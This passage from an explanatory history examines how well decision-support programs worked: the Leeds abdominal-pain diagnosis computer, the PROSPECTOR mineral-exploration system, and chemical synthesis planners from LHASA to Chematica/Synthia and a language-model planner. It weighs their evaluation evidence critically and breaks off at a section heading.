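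Some later results suggest that the computer itself helped. In hospitals that had used the system for years, perforations and negative laparotomies moved back towards their old rates when the computer was unavailable, even though doctors still filled in the forms. De Dombal, Dallos and McAdam (1991), in *Can computer aided teaching packages improve clinical care*, studied 12,506 patients at Whipps Cross Hospital in London and Airedale General Hospital in Yorkshire. Doctors with the form and the computer's advice did better than doctors with the form alone. But doctors with the form and a computer-based teaching package did at least as well as those who got the computer's advice on each patient. This suggests that much of what the program contributed was knowledge that doctors could learn in advance.

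These comparisons also used different groups of doctors in different periods. Randomised trials are less vulnerable to such differences, but Liu, Wyatt and colleagues (2006), in *Systematic reviews of clinical decision tools for acute abdominal pain*, found only one that measured the effect on patients and decisions. It had four groups and 5,193 patients. Doctors without a decision tool admitted 42.8% of their patients to hospital, while the three groups with some form of support admitted 34.2% to 38.5%. The trial found no clear difference in perforations or negative laparotomies, which had improved sharply in the before-and-after studies.

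The doctors' diagnoses also suggested a benefit from support, but the evidence was weaker than for admissions. Doctors with support identified 42–48% of true cases, compared with 28.4% for those without a tool, but the difference was not statistically significant. There was almost no difference in false alarms. The trial could also have missed a moderate effect on perforations, because each group probably had too few cases of appendicitis. About one patient in eight had appendicitis in the eight-centre study, and at that rate each group would have had only about 160 cases. The trial may also not be independent of the eight-centre study, since it had 5,193 patients and Whipps Cross contributed 5,194 to that study.

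Of the benefits to patients and hospitals, the reduction in admissions has the strongest evidence, and it makes sense if doctors became better at recognising non-specific pain. The evidence that the system prevented perforations is much weaker. The form probably accounts for about half the gain in diagnostic accuracy. The computer seems to have added something, but good teaching might have had the same effect.

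None of this shows what doctors did when the program was wrong. Adams and colleagues worried that users might "fall under the spell" of the computer and concluded that they had not, but this was an impression. Their paper gives no count of how often a doctor with the right diagnosis abandoned it for the program's wrong one. There were many opportunities for this error, since the program's first choice was wrong in almost a third of the 5,739 cases that had both a program answer and a final diagnosis.

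### Why the program travelled badly

The program was right in 91.8% of cases in 1971 and 68.2% in the eight-centre study. Its accuracy was lower still in Scotland, where Sutton (1989), in *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?*, tested the original program and an amended version on 6,962 cases from three hospitals. The original was right in 48–59% of cases, the amended version in 56–62% and the doctors in 65%. Sutton concluded that systems based on Bayes' rule had no useful role in diagnosing acute abdominal pain.

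One reason the counts from one hospital can mislead in another is that the mix of patients differs. In the eight-centre study's baseline period, 51% of the patients at Leeds General Infirmary had non-specific pain, compared with 67% at Whipps Cross. Suppose the program from the earlier example is used at a hospital where 80 of every 100 patients have non-specific pain, 15 have appendicitis and 5 have gallbladder inflammation. A patient there with guarding and pain in the lower right has a 63% chance of appendicitis, but the program, still using the old counts, prints 83%.

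Doctors in different places also use words differently. Suppose those in the new hospital write "guarding" whenever a patient flinches, and so record it in 50% of patients with non-specific pain and 90% of those with appendicitis. The true probability of appendicitis drops to 47%, and non-specific pain becomes the more likely diagnosis. The program still prints 83%, without any warning that the word is being used differently. Hasman warned that the system could become dangerous to use in these circumstances and noted that doctors needed training before it worked well in a new place.

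Even within Leeds, the program was far less accurate in the emergency department than on the surgical wards of the same hospital. In the emergency department study by Wilson and colleagues, it was right in 69.9% of surgical disorders. Patients reach an emergency department earlier in their illness and with a wider range of conditions. The original program did not cover gynaecological or urinary causes, so when one of these was responsible, every diagnosis it could give was wrong. According to Hasman, attempts to widen its scope made it less accurate.

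The pattern extends beyond the Leeds program. Liu and colleagues pooled studies of decision tools for abdominal pain and compared their diagnostic odds ratios. This ratio is the odds of a positive result in someone with the disease divided by the odds in someone without it. It was 8.2 times as high when investigators tested a tool where it was developed as when they tested it elsewhere. For example, a tool that correctly identifies 90% of people with appendicitis and 90% of people without it has a ratio of 9 ÷ (1/9) = 81. Dividing by 8.2 gives about 10, the ratio of a tool that gets only 76% of each group right.

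Tools also scored better when their own developers tested them, with a ratio three times as high. Developers may know better how to use their tool, or they may unintentionally make choices that favour it. Either way, results from the hospital where a tool was developed are a poor guide to how well it will work at another.

Sutton's figures are strong evidence against installing the program unchanged, but they don't rule out that it could help, since a less accurate program may still be right in cases where the doctor is wrong. The diagnoses missing from the original program also put it at a disadvantage, though the amended version did not beat the doctors either.

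The doctors' initial accuracy seems to matter more. Doctors in the eight-centre study started at about 46%, so they had a lot to gain from a program that was right in 68% of cases. Sutton's doctors were already at 65%, which was higher than the program's accuracy there. In a later European study, some hospitals where an experienced doctor saw the patient first improved little.

### What busy hospitals did with it

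In 1987 seven health districts in north-west England introduced the system on trial. *Computer aided diagnosis of abdominal pain* (Clyma and Lancaster, 1993) reports that after twelve months only two still used it routinely.

Time was one obstacle. A consultation on the desktop version took about five minutes, according to Hasman, and a doctor might see 15 to 20 patients a day. Even in the eight-centre study, where enthusiasts ran the project, doctors used the computer themselves in only 44.5% of the cases where the design called for it. Research assistants, whom most hospitals would not have had, ran it in about another 30%.

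Doctors who feel sure of a diagnosis also have little reason to spend those five minutes. Hasman describes a study of a different program, which advised on treating fractures. Before consulting it, trainee doctors were more than 90% confident in their diagnoses and treatment plans, yet fewer than 60% of the diagnoses were correct. An aid that doctors must choose to consult will miss many of the cases where they are wrong without suspecting it. Hasman concluded that programs like the Leeds one would be widely used only as part of a system that already held the patient's data.

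A paper form needs neither a computer nor an assistant. Liu and colleagues estimated, under stated assumptions, that a paper checklist was likely to be 100 to 900 times more cost-effective than a computer-based tool. Cheaper computers and electronic records have weakened the economic argument for paper since 2006, but there is still just as strong a clinical argument for testing a program against a good form as well as against unaided doctors.

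## PROSPECTOR: judging mineral sites from geologists' rules

The Leeds team could count thousands of earlier patients, but geologists looking for new mines have far fewer cases because large ore deposits are rare. In the 1970s, researchers at SRI, a research institute in California, therefore followed MYCIN's example and built a program from experts' judgements. PROSPECTOR advised geologists on whether a site was likely to contain metals such as copper, zinc or uranium. Its developers wanted it eventually to stand in for a panel of experienced geologists. *Computer-Based Consultation System for Mineral Exploration* points out that companies and government agencies can seldom convene such a panel.

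Peter Hart and Richard Duda led the PROSPECTOR project, and the US Geological Survey paid for it. Nilsson (2010), who joined the project, recounts how they met with specialists in particular kinds of deposit and wrote out what each one looked for.

### A deposit model as a network

A geologist's model of a deposit type describes the rocks in which it forms and the signs it leaves. The SRI team broke each model into assertions that might be true or false at a given site, then joined them with rules. Nilsson gives two rules about massive sulfide deposits, which are bodies of metal-bearing sulfur minerals:

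- Rocks with crystal-shaped cavities suggest the presence of sulfides.
- Barite, a heavy pale mineral, lying over sulfides suggests a massive sulfide deposit.

The two rules were chained, so a geologist's report of cavities strengthened the case for sulfides, which in turn strengthened the case for a deposit. The program also held a classification of minerals, so it could infer sulfides directly if the user entered galena, an ore of lead. The team called these linked assertions an inference network.

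Each link in PROSPECTOR had two likelihood ratios, instead of the single certainty factor that MYCIN gave each rule. The program multiplied the odds of the conclusion by the first ratio if the finding was present and by the second if it was absent. The table shows two findings with invented frequencies.

| Finding | Sites with a deposit | Other sites | Ratio if present | Ratio if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
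| Crystal-shaped cavities | 60% | 3% | 20 | 0.41 |
| Suitable host rock | 98% | 49% | 2 | 0.04 |

Each rule needs more than one number because the presence of a feature can change the probability of a deposit by a very different amount than its absence. Suppose 1% of sites have a deposit. Finding cavities raises the probability to about 17%, while finding none lowers it only to 0.4%, since many deposits lack them. Finding the host rock raises the probability to just 2%, but its absence lowers it to 0.04%, which almost rules the site out.

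Geologists are often unsure what they have seen, so PROSPECTOR accepted answers from −5 (certainly absent) to 5 (certainly present), with 0 for no opinion. It then adjusted the probability in proportion to the certainty of the answer. An answer of 5 about the cavities raised the probability from 1% to 17%, an answer of 3 raised it three fifths as far, to about 10.5%, and an answer of 0 left it at 1%. The program treated its own intermediate conclusions in the same way. If its conclusion about the sulfides was only fairly certain, the rule about barite had only part of its effect.

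The user could also volunteer a finding at any time, which MYCIN did not allow. PROSPECTOR then calculated which further piece of information would most change the probability in question, and asked for it.

### One fact counted twice

Suppose the site with the cavities has a second finding, also with a ratio of 20. The odds of a deposit start at 1 to 99. The first finding raises them to 20 to 99, a probability of 17%. If the second is independent of the first, it raises them to 400 to 99, a probability of 80%. A company might order another survey at 17% and start drilling at 80%.

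Now suppose the second finding comes from a laboratory's description of a rock sample, which mentions cavities because the sample came from the outcrop the geologist had already described. The two records would agree whether or not there was a deposit, so the second adds nothing and the correct probability is still about 17%. Findings can also partly overlap. If the second finding has a ratio of only 3 once the first is known, the correct probability is 38%.

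The program's explanation may not expose the mistake. It would show two individually sound rules, and a user might well feel more confident after seeing two reasons than one. To catch the error, the user has to know where each observation came from.

PROSPECTOR's use of Bayes' rule improved on MYCIN's method, but according to Nilsson it gave valid probabilities only for certain kinds of network. Even in a belief network, someone has to notice that two findings are connected and add the connection.

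### Agreeing with the expert

In 1980 the US Department of Energy was estimating the country's uranium resources, and SRI tried PROSPECTOR on part of the task. Gaschnig (1980), in *An Application of the Prospector System to DOE's National Uranium Resource Evaluation*, first compared the program's scores with those of Ruffin Rackley, the geologist who had designed its model of uranium deposits in sandstone. Both scored eight regions from −5 to 5 using the same data.

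| Region | Rackley | PROSPECTOR |
|---|---|---|
| Ambrosia Lake | 5.00 | 4.39 |
| Shirley Basin | 4.95 | 4.13 |
| Gas Hills | 4.90 | 4.37 |
| Crooks Gap | 4.70 | 4.26 |
| Powder River | 4.40 | 4.40 |
| Black Hills | 3.50 | 4.33 |
| Oil Mountain | 1.70 | 3.32 |
| Fox Hills | 1.50 | 2.17 |

The average difference was 0.69 on the ten-point scale. The program's intermediate conclusions were about as close to Rackley's, which suggests that it reached similar scores for similar reasons.

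The 6.9% average difference makes the match look closer than it was. PROSPECTOR and Rackley both gave all eight regions positive scores, so they used less than half of the scale. A program that gave every region 4.4 would have differed from Rackley by about 1.06 on average. PROSPECTOR did better mainly because it gave the two weakest regions lower scores. It scored the other six almost the same, and the lowest of them was Shirley Basin, which Rackley ranked second. The eight regions had also served as case studies for fine-tuning the model, so some agreement was to be expected.

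Comparing the program's scores with Rackley's can show whether the programmers copied his reasoning correctly, but checking the reasoning itself requires drilling. If he had overrated some sign of uranium, the program would have overrated it too, so even perfect agreement would not have shown that he was right. Gaschnig chose this comparison because there was no objective measure of how well geologists themselves performed.

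The pilot study that followed found a more convincing use for the program, which was to locate the disagreements between geologists that most affected its scores. Several geologists independently filled in questionnaires about five new regions. In four of these, the program's scores differed by at most 1.1 depending on whose answers it used. For the fifth, Northwest Gillette in Wyoming, one geologist's answers gave a score of 0.1 and the others' gave more than 3.4. The program's intermediate scores showed that much of the gap came from the section on sediments, where the first geologist's answers gave 0.04 and the others' gave 3.92 and 4.79. The geologists could then discuss that point and leave aside disagreements that hardly affected the result. The program could help in this way even if it was wrong about the uranium, as long as it represented the argument accurately.

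### What the program predicted at Mount Tolman

Other early tests used deposits whose location was already known. In *Can Computer Models Aid Exploration*, for example, the program used surface data to pick out the richest part of Island Copper, a deposit in British Columbia. PROSPECTOR is best known for its work on a molybdenum deposit at Mount Tolman in Washington State. Campbell, Hollister, Duda and Hart reported this work in *Science* in September 1982, in "Recognition of a Hidden Mineral Deposit by an Artificial Intelligence Program". SRI's web page for *PROSPECTOR* (Hart, Duda and Einaudi, 1978) describes the deposit as "hitherto unknown".

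Part of it was well known. Western Mining History's *Mount Tolman*, a copy of the US Geological Survey's record, dates the discovery to 1912. One company drilled about 14 km of holes there between 1964 and 1976. Another, AMAX, signed an agreement in 1978 and drilled a further 118 km in a two-year programme. In a 1985 letter that Nilsson quotes, Duda, Hart and Reboh explained that a large mining company, almost certainly AMAX, had already found an ore body by drilling more than 200 holes in one region. They also knew it intended to drill more.

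The SRI team gave the program maps based on the earlier exploration. Its rules came mainly from Victor Hollister, a specialist in this type of deposit, and Alan Campbell. The program applied these rules across the whole area and produced a new map with scores from −5 to 5. The company had already planned an open pit in the largest of the high-scoring areas. But the map also predicted a large region of ore that nobody had found, and marked other ground as barren.

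The company then drilled its additional holes. According to Duda and colleagues, the results matched the map remarkably well in both the new ore region and the barren areas.

This was a better test of the program's geology than the uranium comparison. The team made its predictions before the new drilling, and the company chose the holes for its own purposes, so some holes tested ground that the program had scored poorly. However, the evidence comes from the program's designers and concerns one site. "Remarkable" agreement is also harder to assess than a count of hits and misses. Extending a known ore body is easier than finding one in unexplored country, and a geologist with the same maps might have predicted the extension too.

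Mount Tolman is much weaker evidence that PROSPECTOR improved human decisions. The company had decided to drill before it had the program's advice, so the case doesn't show that the advice led to a better choice.

The prediction did not lead to a mine either. AMAX gave up its lease in 1982, after it and the Colville Confederated Tribes, who own the land, could not agree on when to start production. Duda and colleagues said the deposit was not mined because depressed conditions in the industry made it unprofitable, and they called their success "scientific rather than economic". The federal record lists some lead, copper and silver from older workings in the 1930s but no molybdenum production.

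### The 100-million-dollar deposit

Many accounts nevertheless give the discovery a dollar value. The *PROSPECTOR* entry in the online glossary *Terms from Artificial Intelligence* credits the program with helping to discover, in 1984, a deposit worth 100 million dollars. It gives no source for the figure, and the date is two years after both the report in *Science* and the end of the lease.

The total of 100 million dollars doesn't fit the deposit either. Lasmanis and Utterback (1995), in *The Mount Tolman porphyry molybdenum-copper deposit, Ferry County, Washington*, put the deposit at more than 2.18 billion tonnes of low-grade ore, of which 816 million could be mined from an open pit. AMAX's plan would have recovered about 727,000 tons of molybdenum sulfide, containing roughly 870 million pounds of the metal. Even if the copper were counted as worth nothing, 100 million dollars would value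 the molybdenum at 11 cents a pound, when it normally sells for dollars a pound.

The sum is therefore far below the value of the metal in the ground, though nobody earned anything from the molybdenum. Most of the metal in AMAX's plan would have come from ore that drilling had already found, so only the extension can be credited to PROSPECTOR.

### PROSPECTOR at the Geological Survey

The Geological Survey took over the program and adapted it to assess the mineral resources of whole regions. Geologists doing this work have patchy data and many deposit types to consider, and may overlook one. *The muPROSPECTOR Mineral Consultant System* (McCammon, 1986) describes a small version for the IBM PC that covered seven deposit types and helped assess part of New England. McCammon expected fixed rules to make results more consistent between areas and teams, and to help geologists find the source of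 a disagreement, much as PROSPECTOR had at Northwest Gillette.

This version dropped the likelihood ratios. It expressed its conclusions in words such as "probable" and "speculative", because McCammon thought nobody could yet represent the certainty of geological evidence adequately in numbers. Users answered yes, no or don't know. If a question had no alternative line of enquiry, the program treated "don't know" as "no".

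In the earlier example, having no information about the host rock should leave the probability at 1%, while knowing that the rock is unsuitable lowers it to 0.04%. With this simplification, a program that treats the two answers alike could dismiss a site just because nobody has surveyed it.

PROSPECTOR's successor dealt with missing information more carefully. *Prospector II* (McCammon, 1994) describes how a geologist entered the findings for an area and the program compared them with its deposit models. The program ranked the models and showed which findings fit each one, which didn't, and what was missing. By 1996 it held 86 models and information on more than 140 deposits, according to a summary by McCammon that Nilsson quotes. The geologist could revise the findings and run the comparison again.

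Prospector II thus worked partly as a checklist, rather like the Leeds form. A geologist can use a list of missing findings to decide what to look for next, even if they distrust the ranking.

### Maps that learn from known deposits

At Mount Tolman, PROSPECTOR scored a whole map using an expert's rules. Many later mineral-potential maps use numbers derived from known deposits instead. A common method, weights of evidence, divides a region into small cells and compares how often a feature, such as a nearby fault, occurs in cells with and without a known deposit.

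Suppose 12 of the 20 cells with deposits are near a fault, and so are 98 of the 980 other cells. The likelihood ratio for being near a fault is 60% ÷ 10% = 6, and the ratio for not being near one is 40% ÷ 90% = 0.44. PROSPECTOR's geologists had to estimate these same two ratios. The method takes the logarithm of each ratio so that it can add the evidence from several map layers instead of multiplying it. It can still count a fact twice, for example when a map of faults and a map of valleys largely trace the same lines.

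Yang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Prediction and practical application of bauxite mineralization in Wuzhengdao area, Guizhou, China*, combined this method with machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in examples without an expert writing rules. The most promising 10% of the area on the resulting map contained 95.9% of the deposits, nearly ten times as many as expected by chance. Such a map could greatly narrow a search, but these were deposits that people had already found. If they had looked mostly near roads or old mines, a map could score well by marking the places where people had looked.

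The shortage of examples is severe in some places. *Mineral Resource Prediction Using Advanced Data Analysis and Machine Learning* describes a 2020 study in British Columbia that trained a model on 474 samples, then used it to estimate probabilities for another 8,071. The study labelled samples by the nearest known mineral occurrence within 2.5 km, and 100 of the training samples had no such label. A sample with no known occurrence nearby may come from barren ground or from ground that nobody has examined closely. A model trained to treat the two alike will tend to score unexplored ground too low.

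*Learning and Expertise in Mineral Exploration Decision-Making* makes a related criticism of relying on technology alone. Explorers in new territory have large gaps in their data, and a better way of measuring rocks does not by itself show them where to measure. *Mineral prospectivity modelling and virtual geologists*, from the Geological Survey of Finland (GTK), reports concern among geologists about the reliability of computed results.

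### Company claims and drill holes

Several start-ups now sell or use machine learning for exploration. *Ground truths* (March 2025), a press article, names KoBold Metals, Earth AI and VerAI. It describes two aims: to improve the odds of finding deposits at the surface, and to detect underground ones that current techniques miss.

The company Earth AI announced that it had found molybdenum near Armidale in Australia, on land others believed to be barren. It drilled four holes there over eight months and reported high-grade ore. Its founder, Roman Teslyuk, counted these with four earlier holes elsewhere and claimed a success rate of one in eight.

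If the company's account is right, this is closer to a discovery than Mount Tolman was, because the model led people to drill in a new place. But with only one success in eight, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from less than 1% to about 50%. Showing that the model did better than geologists would also require a comparison with holes that geologists chose without it in similar country.

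A company that finds ore in a drill hole is also still far from opening a mine. At Mount Tolman, AMAX drilled a grid of holes about 61 metres apart to measure its reserves and tested how much metal it could extract, but it still did not open a mine. Outsiders can judge how far a company has progressed towards a mine if it reports the depth and grade of every hole, including the empty ones, but not if it says only that its software found a deposit.

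### Why it is hard to learn when to trust such a program

A surgeon who operates for appendicitis finds out within hours whether the diagnosis was right, but a geologist may wait years to learn whether a site was worth drilling, and the answer can be ambiguous even then. An empty hole does not prove a high score wrong, since the ore may lie a short distance away. Geologists call a mineral deposit an ore only if someone can extract it at a profit, so a correct prediction about the rock can still fail commercially if prices fall.

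Each answer is also expensive. AMAX spent about 10.2 million dollars on drilling at Mount Tolman between August 1978 and December 1980, or roughly 86 dollars a metre. At that rate, a 300-metre hole cost about 26,000 dollars. Suppose geologists working alone find a worthwhile deposit at 1% of the sites they drill, and a program would double that to 2%. To have a good chance of detecting the improvement, a trial would need about 2,300 sites chosen with the program and as many chosen without it. Drilling just one 300-metre hole at every site would cost around 120 million dollars in total at 1980 prices.

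No individual geologist will see that many results. Someone who drills ten sites a year at a 1% success rate can expect one success in a decade. A program that doubled the rate would raise that to two, a difference that luck alone could easily produce.

The results that do come back are also mostly from high-scoring sites. A company may drill a site because a program scored it highly, and discover that the score was wrong. But when the program gives a low score and the geologist agrees, nobody drills, and any ore stays hidden. The geologist then never learns about the omission error, and may come to trust low scores only because nothing has contradicted them. At Mount Tolman, unusually, the company drilled some of the low-scoring ground anyway.

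Without good feedback, geologists have to judge a program by signs such as whether its reasons sound sensible or its scores match their own opinion. Sensible reasons can mislead them when the program counts a fact twice, and matching scores can mislead them when they and the program share a mistaken theory. A company could learn more by recording the program's score and the geologist's estimate before drilling each hole, then comparing both with the grade of the rock, which is known much sooner than whether the site will become a mine. The company would also have to drill a few sites that the program rejects, which is hard to justify to investors when each hole is so expensive.

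## Synthesis planning in chemistry: from hand-written rules to Synthia

A program's advice on how to make a molecule is much quicker to check than advice on where to drill, because a chemist can try it in a laboratory and often see within days whether the first steps work. Unlike DENDRAL, a synthesis planner starts from a known structure and looks for a series of reactions that would produce it. Researchers have built such planners from hand-written rules, records of published reactions and, most recently, language models, and the different kinds tend to make different mistakes.

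### Working backwards from the target

Chemists usually plan a synthesis in reverse, a method called retrosynthesis. For example, a chemist who wants to make isoamyl acetate, which gives banana flavouring its smell, can start from the fact that it is an ester, a type of molecule that forms when an acid reacts with an alcohol. Cutting the ester bond on paper leaves acetic acid, the acid in vinegar, and isoamyl alcohol. Suppliers sell both, so the plan is complete after one step, and the chemist can make the ester by reacting them. If nobody sold isoamyl alcohol, it would become the next target, and the chemist would look for a reaction that produces it.

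A larger molecule has many bonds to cut, and several reactions might form each one. With 50 options per step, a chemist working backwards has 2,500 possible routes after two steps and about 312 million after five. With 100 options, which is closer to what one modern program considers, there are ten billion routes after five steps. Natural products, the molecules that living things make, can take dozens of steps to synthesize.

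Most of these paths are useless because they lead to materials that nobody sells or include a reaction that would damage another part of the molecule. A planner therefore needs reliable knowledge of reactions and a way to avoid examining most of the paths.

### Corey's programs

Robert Woodward, the leading figure in chemical synthesis in the 1950s, presented planning as an act of individual creativity. E. J. Corey, who had to teach the subject when he arrived at Harvard in 1960, thought that good plans shared patterns. Hepler-Smith (2018), in *A Way of Thinking Backwards*, recounts how Corey turned these patterns into a method for students and, with Todd Wipke, into a computer program. The Harvard Crimson's *Two Men Here Decode Molecule Using Computers* (1969) reported the hope that a student would one day draw a structure and have a computer work out the synthesis.

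The program, later named LHASA, divided the work with the chemist using it. The chemist drew the target on an electronic tablet and chose a general strategy. The program searched its knowledge base for reactions that fitted the strategy, discarded impossible structures and displayed molecules that could be converted into the target in one step. The chemist picked the promising ones, and the program worked back another step from those. Because the chemist made these choices, the program never had to search millions of paths.

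Supplying the knowledge was slow, as it had been for DENDRAL. The strategy for the Diels-Alder reaction, an important ring-forming reaction, took eleven flow charts. The team estimated that designing the charts for each new strategy would take up to six chemists several weeks. Corey hoped that 20 to 30 leading universities would contribute, but most interested researchers started their own programs instead.

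Few chemists used LHASA to plan their own syntheses. According to one who did, most others found it hard to learn, thought its knowledge was too limited, and hated the idea of sharing a favourite puzzle with a machine.

Corey's method was far more successful than his program. To write the rules, his group had to spell out what skilled chemists did without thinking, and textbooks then taught this to students who had only pencil and paper. Hepler-Smith found 1,303 articles with "total synthesis" in the title that the *Journal of the American Chemical Society* had published since 1990, and 28% of them mentioned retrosynthetic analysis by name. As with the teaching package in the Leeds studies, people could learn much of the useful knowledge and apply it without the computer.

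### How Chematica forbids a step and chooses a route

Bartosz Grzybowski and colleagues began the work that led to Chematica in the early 2000s, aiming to automate the whole synthesis plan. In an article published by the Federation of Asian Chemical Societies (FACS, 2020), Grzybowski says earlier programs proposed routes that failed in the laboratory or handled only targets whose syntheses a trained chemist could plan unaided. His team spent about a decade writing reaction rules by hand. Chematica had roughly 50,000 rules in 2018 and more than 100,000 by 2020.

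Each rule describes the bonds that change and the conditions under which the reaction should work. Suppose the target is isoamyl lactate. Cutting the ester bond gives isoamyl alcohol and lactic acid, the acid in sour milk. But lactic acid also contains an alcohol group, so its molecules can react with one another. A rule that specifies only "make an ester from an acid and an alcohol" doesn't account for this side reaction.

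To write a Chematica rule, the chemists considered nearly 400 groups of atoms that might interfere with the reaction. If a molecule contains an interfering group, the program rejects the step or marks the group for protection, which means attaching a cap and removing it later. Further checks exclude badly strained structures and penalise reactions likely to produce a mixture.

A scoring function then rates each partial plan, with lower scores being better. In one version that Grzybowski describes, a reaction adds 40 points, protecting a group adds 120, and an unresolved conflict adds enough points to rule the plan out in practice. Three ordinary steps add 120 points, while two steps add 200 if one of them needs protection, so this part of the score favours the longer plan. The molecules still to be made also add points, according to their size and complexity.

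The program extends the partial plan with the best score, scores the results and repeats. If a plan's score becomes poor, the program returns to an earlier alternative. It can stop when every starting material is commercially available or has a known synthesis.

Because this method judges one step at a time, it usually abandons a good route if one of the backward steps makes the molecule more complicated, even when that step allows a great simplification afterwards. The team therefore added about 100,000 two-step combinations and other strategies that cover several steps. For ramelteon, a sleep medicine, the program found only a 13-step route after several hours without these strategies, but found an 8-step route in about ten minutes with them.

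The developers deliberately made Chematica cautious. Grzybowski writes that colleagues would declare that the program did not work if they found one mistake in a plan, although their own plans had often failed. Rejecting all of a program's advice because of one error is a form of under-reliance, and the team was willing to miss some inspired but risky routes to avoid provoking it.

### Eight targets in the laboratory

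The chemical supplier MilliporeSigma, formerly Sigma-Aldrich, was interested in Chematica but wanted to know whether its routes worked. *Efficient Syntheses of Diverse, Medicinally Relevant Targets Planned by Computer* (Klucznik, Mikulak-Klucznik and colleagues, 2018) reports the test. The company chose six valuable compounds that its chemists had struggled to make. The researchers added dronedarone, a heart drug whose known syntheses were covered by dozens of patents, and a natural product that nobody had yet synthesised.

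Chematica planned each route without human help. This took 15 to 20 minutes for every target except dronedarone, which took several hours on an older version of the software. The chemists used the highest-scoring route if it differed substantially from earlier ones and its starting materials were immediately available. In three cases it did not meet these conditions, so they used the second-highest-scoring route. The chemists could adjust details such as temperature, solvent and catalyst but could not change the route.

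Company chemists made four of the targets. They could attempt each step only three to five times and had eight weeks per target, with at most 70 hours at the bench. Students with little experience of long syntheses made the other four, with three to four months for each.

All eight syntheses succeeded. The table gives the overall yield (the share of the theoretical maximum obtained after all the steps) for five targets that have an earlier yield for comparison.

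| Target | Earlier route | Chematica's route |
|---|---|---|
| Inhibitor of two proteins linked to cancer | about 1% | 6 to 8 times higher |
| Inhibitor of the enzyme ATR | under 10% at the company, about 20% as published | 20–22% |
| Compound active against leukaemia cells | 1% | 60% |
| Breakdown product of the drug lurasidone | about 22% | about 55% |
| Dronedarone | 41% | 39.6% |

This is much stronger evidence than a chemist's opinion of a route on paper, and because the chemists were not allowed to change the route, the program deserves much of the credit. The sizes of the improvements are harder to interpret. The company had picked compounds for which its existing routes worked badly, so there was plenty of room to improve. For the ATR inhibitor, Chematica's yield only matched the published yield, which the company had failed to reproduce. No chemists were given the same targets and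 the same time to find new routes without the program, so some of the gain may have come just from looking again.

Eight successes out of eight are also consistent with a wide range of success rates. If only 70% of such routes worked, there would be about a 6% chance of eight successes in a row.

MilliporeSigma employees co-wrote the paper, and one of them supervised the evaluation. The company's German parent, Merck KGaA, bought Chematica after the experiments and now sells it as Synthia. A prospective buyer has good reason to test a product strictly, but after the purchase both the buyer and the developers could benefit from a favourable report. Sigma-Aldrich's current product page, *SYNTHIA® Retrosynthesis Software*, advertises expert-coded rules and more than 12 million starting materials.

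### Could specialists recognise the program's routes?

Grzybowski recalls that many chemists were unimpressed because they thought the eight targets were too simple. His team then turned to natural products. *Computational planning of the synthesis of complex natural products* (Mikulak-Klucznik, Gołębiowska and colleagues, 2020) describes a test with 20 routes from journals and 20 from Chematica. The researchers redrew all 40 in the same format and asked 18 specialists to score each from 0 (definitely human) to 10 (definitely machine).

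Of the votes on Chematica's routes, 45% correctly attributed them to a machine, 42% attributed them to a human and 13% were undecided. The average score for machine-likeness was 5.17 for the program's routes and 4.58 for the published ones. Given one route of each kind, a specialist would have rated the program's as more machine-like about 53% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. More experienced specialists did no better. The panel also rated the program's routes slightly more elegant on average, at 4.75 out of 10 compared with 4.55.

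The result is good evidence that Chematica could produce plans in the style of experts, but weaker evidence that the plans would work. A specialist can mistake the program's route for a human one and misjudge whether its reactions would succeed. The human routes also came from journals, which publish syntheses that chemists completed.

The team therefore carried out three more routes, to the natural products dauricine, tacamonidine and lamellodysidine A. Nobody had previously reported a synthesis of the last two. All three routes worked, but the chemists had to intervene. For tacamonidine, one stage produced a mixture of the desired form and an unwanted one, in a ratio of 82 to 18 at best, which the chemists had to separate. For lamellodysidine A, they replaced a bromine compound in the plan with a more reactive iodine compound.

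Mikulak-Klucznik and colleagues count 16 Chematica routes that laboratories had confirmed by then, with more than 70 individual reactions. Calculating a success rate would also require the number of routes chemists tried. By 2020 six of the paper's authors were still collaborating with Merck KGaA, though none held stock in the company that had originally owned the program. The FACS article also mentions that a separate team, led by Tim Cernak, used Chematica to find alternative routes to antiviral drugs in case ingredients ran short, and got many of those routes to work.

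### Planners that learn from published reactions

Most newer planners don't require a decade of writing rules by hand. One common type extracts templates, which are patterns of bond changes, from databases of published reactions and uses a neural network trained to choose which templates to try on a given molecule. AiZynthFinder, which AstraZeneca chemists use in drug discovery, works this way. Its developers can add new chemistry by training it on more reactions.

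The databases seldom record failures, however. A program may find thousands of esters made from simple acids and none made from an acid with a troublesome extra group, but the data don't show whether that reaction fails or nobody has tried it. Mikulak-Klucznik and colleagues, whose own system relied on hand-written rules, gave this as one reason published data were not enough for complex molecules. They also pointed out that simple reactions dominate the databases, so a program trained on that data learns to favour them.

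A rival group has since found a similar limitation. Armstrong, Nguyen and colleagues tested AiZynthFinder and their own planner, SynthEx, on 1,098 natural products with no reported synthesis (*Strategy-first synthesis planning for complex natural products*, 2026). SynthEx uses Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro language model. The model first proposes several overall strategies, then writes each step as a list of changes to atoms and bonds, so it is not limited to a template library. It also reviews the finished route and repairs any steps it flags as unworkable. AiZynthFinder fills in the simpler parts of the route.

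| Planner | Targets with a complete route |
|---|---|
| AiZynthFinder, up to 30 minutes per target | 151 (13.8%) |
| SynthEx, language model only | 275 (25.0%) |
| SynthEx, with AiZynthFinder completing its routes | 702 (63.9%) |

The combination did much better than either part because the language model broke complicated molecules into pieces that the template program could handle. On a set of simpler molecules the gap was smaller, 95% to 80%. The comparison did not include Synthia, so we can't tell from it whether a language model would beat a large set of hand-written rules.

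A route counts as "complete" here if all its starting materials are on sale, even if it contains a reaction that doesn't work. The researchers therefore asked ten specialists to rate 148 key steps without knowing which came from SynthEx and which from published syntheses. The specialists rated the two about equally for feasibility, elegance and overall quality, and the published steps slightly higher for strategic value. But the comparison covered only the 47 of 70 eligible targets for which SynthEx's strategy was similar to the published one, so it provides little evidence about the quality of the routes where the strategies differed.

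Other recent systems let chemists guide the planning. *Synthelite* (Nguyen, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner that takes instructions in ordinary language, such as a preferred strategy or a starting material the chemist already has. It met such requirements in up to 95% of tasks. *DeepRetro* (2025) describes a system that checks each proposal before going back another step, and that found new routes to natural products with guidance from an expert. *Rachel* (2026) adds a separate check, after the plan is finished, of whether the starting materials are available. The division of labour between chemist and program resembles LHASA's. These features make a planner more useful to a chemist who knows what she wants, but none of them can confirm that a new reaction will work.

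### How often the routes work, and how they fail

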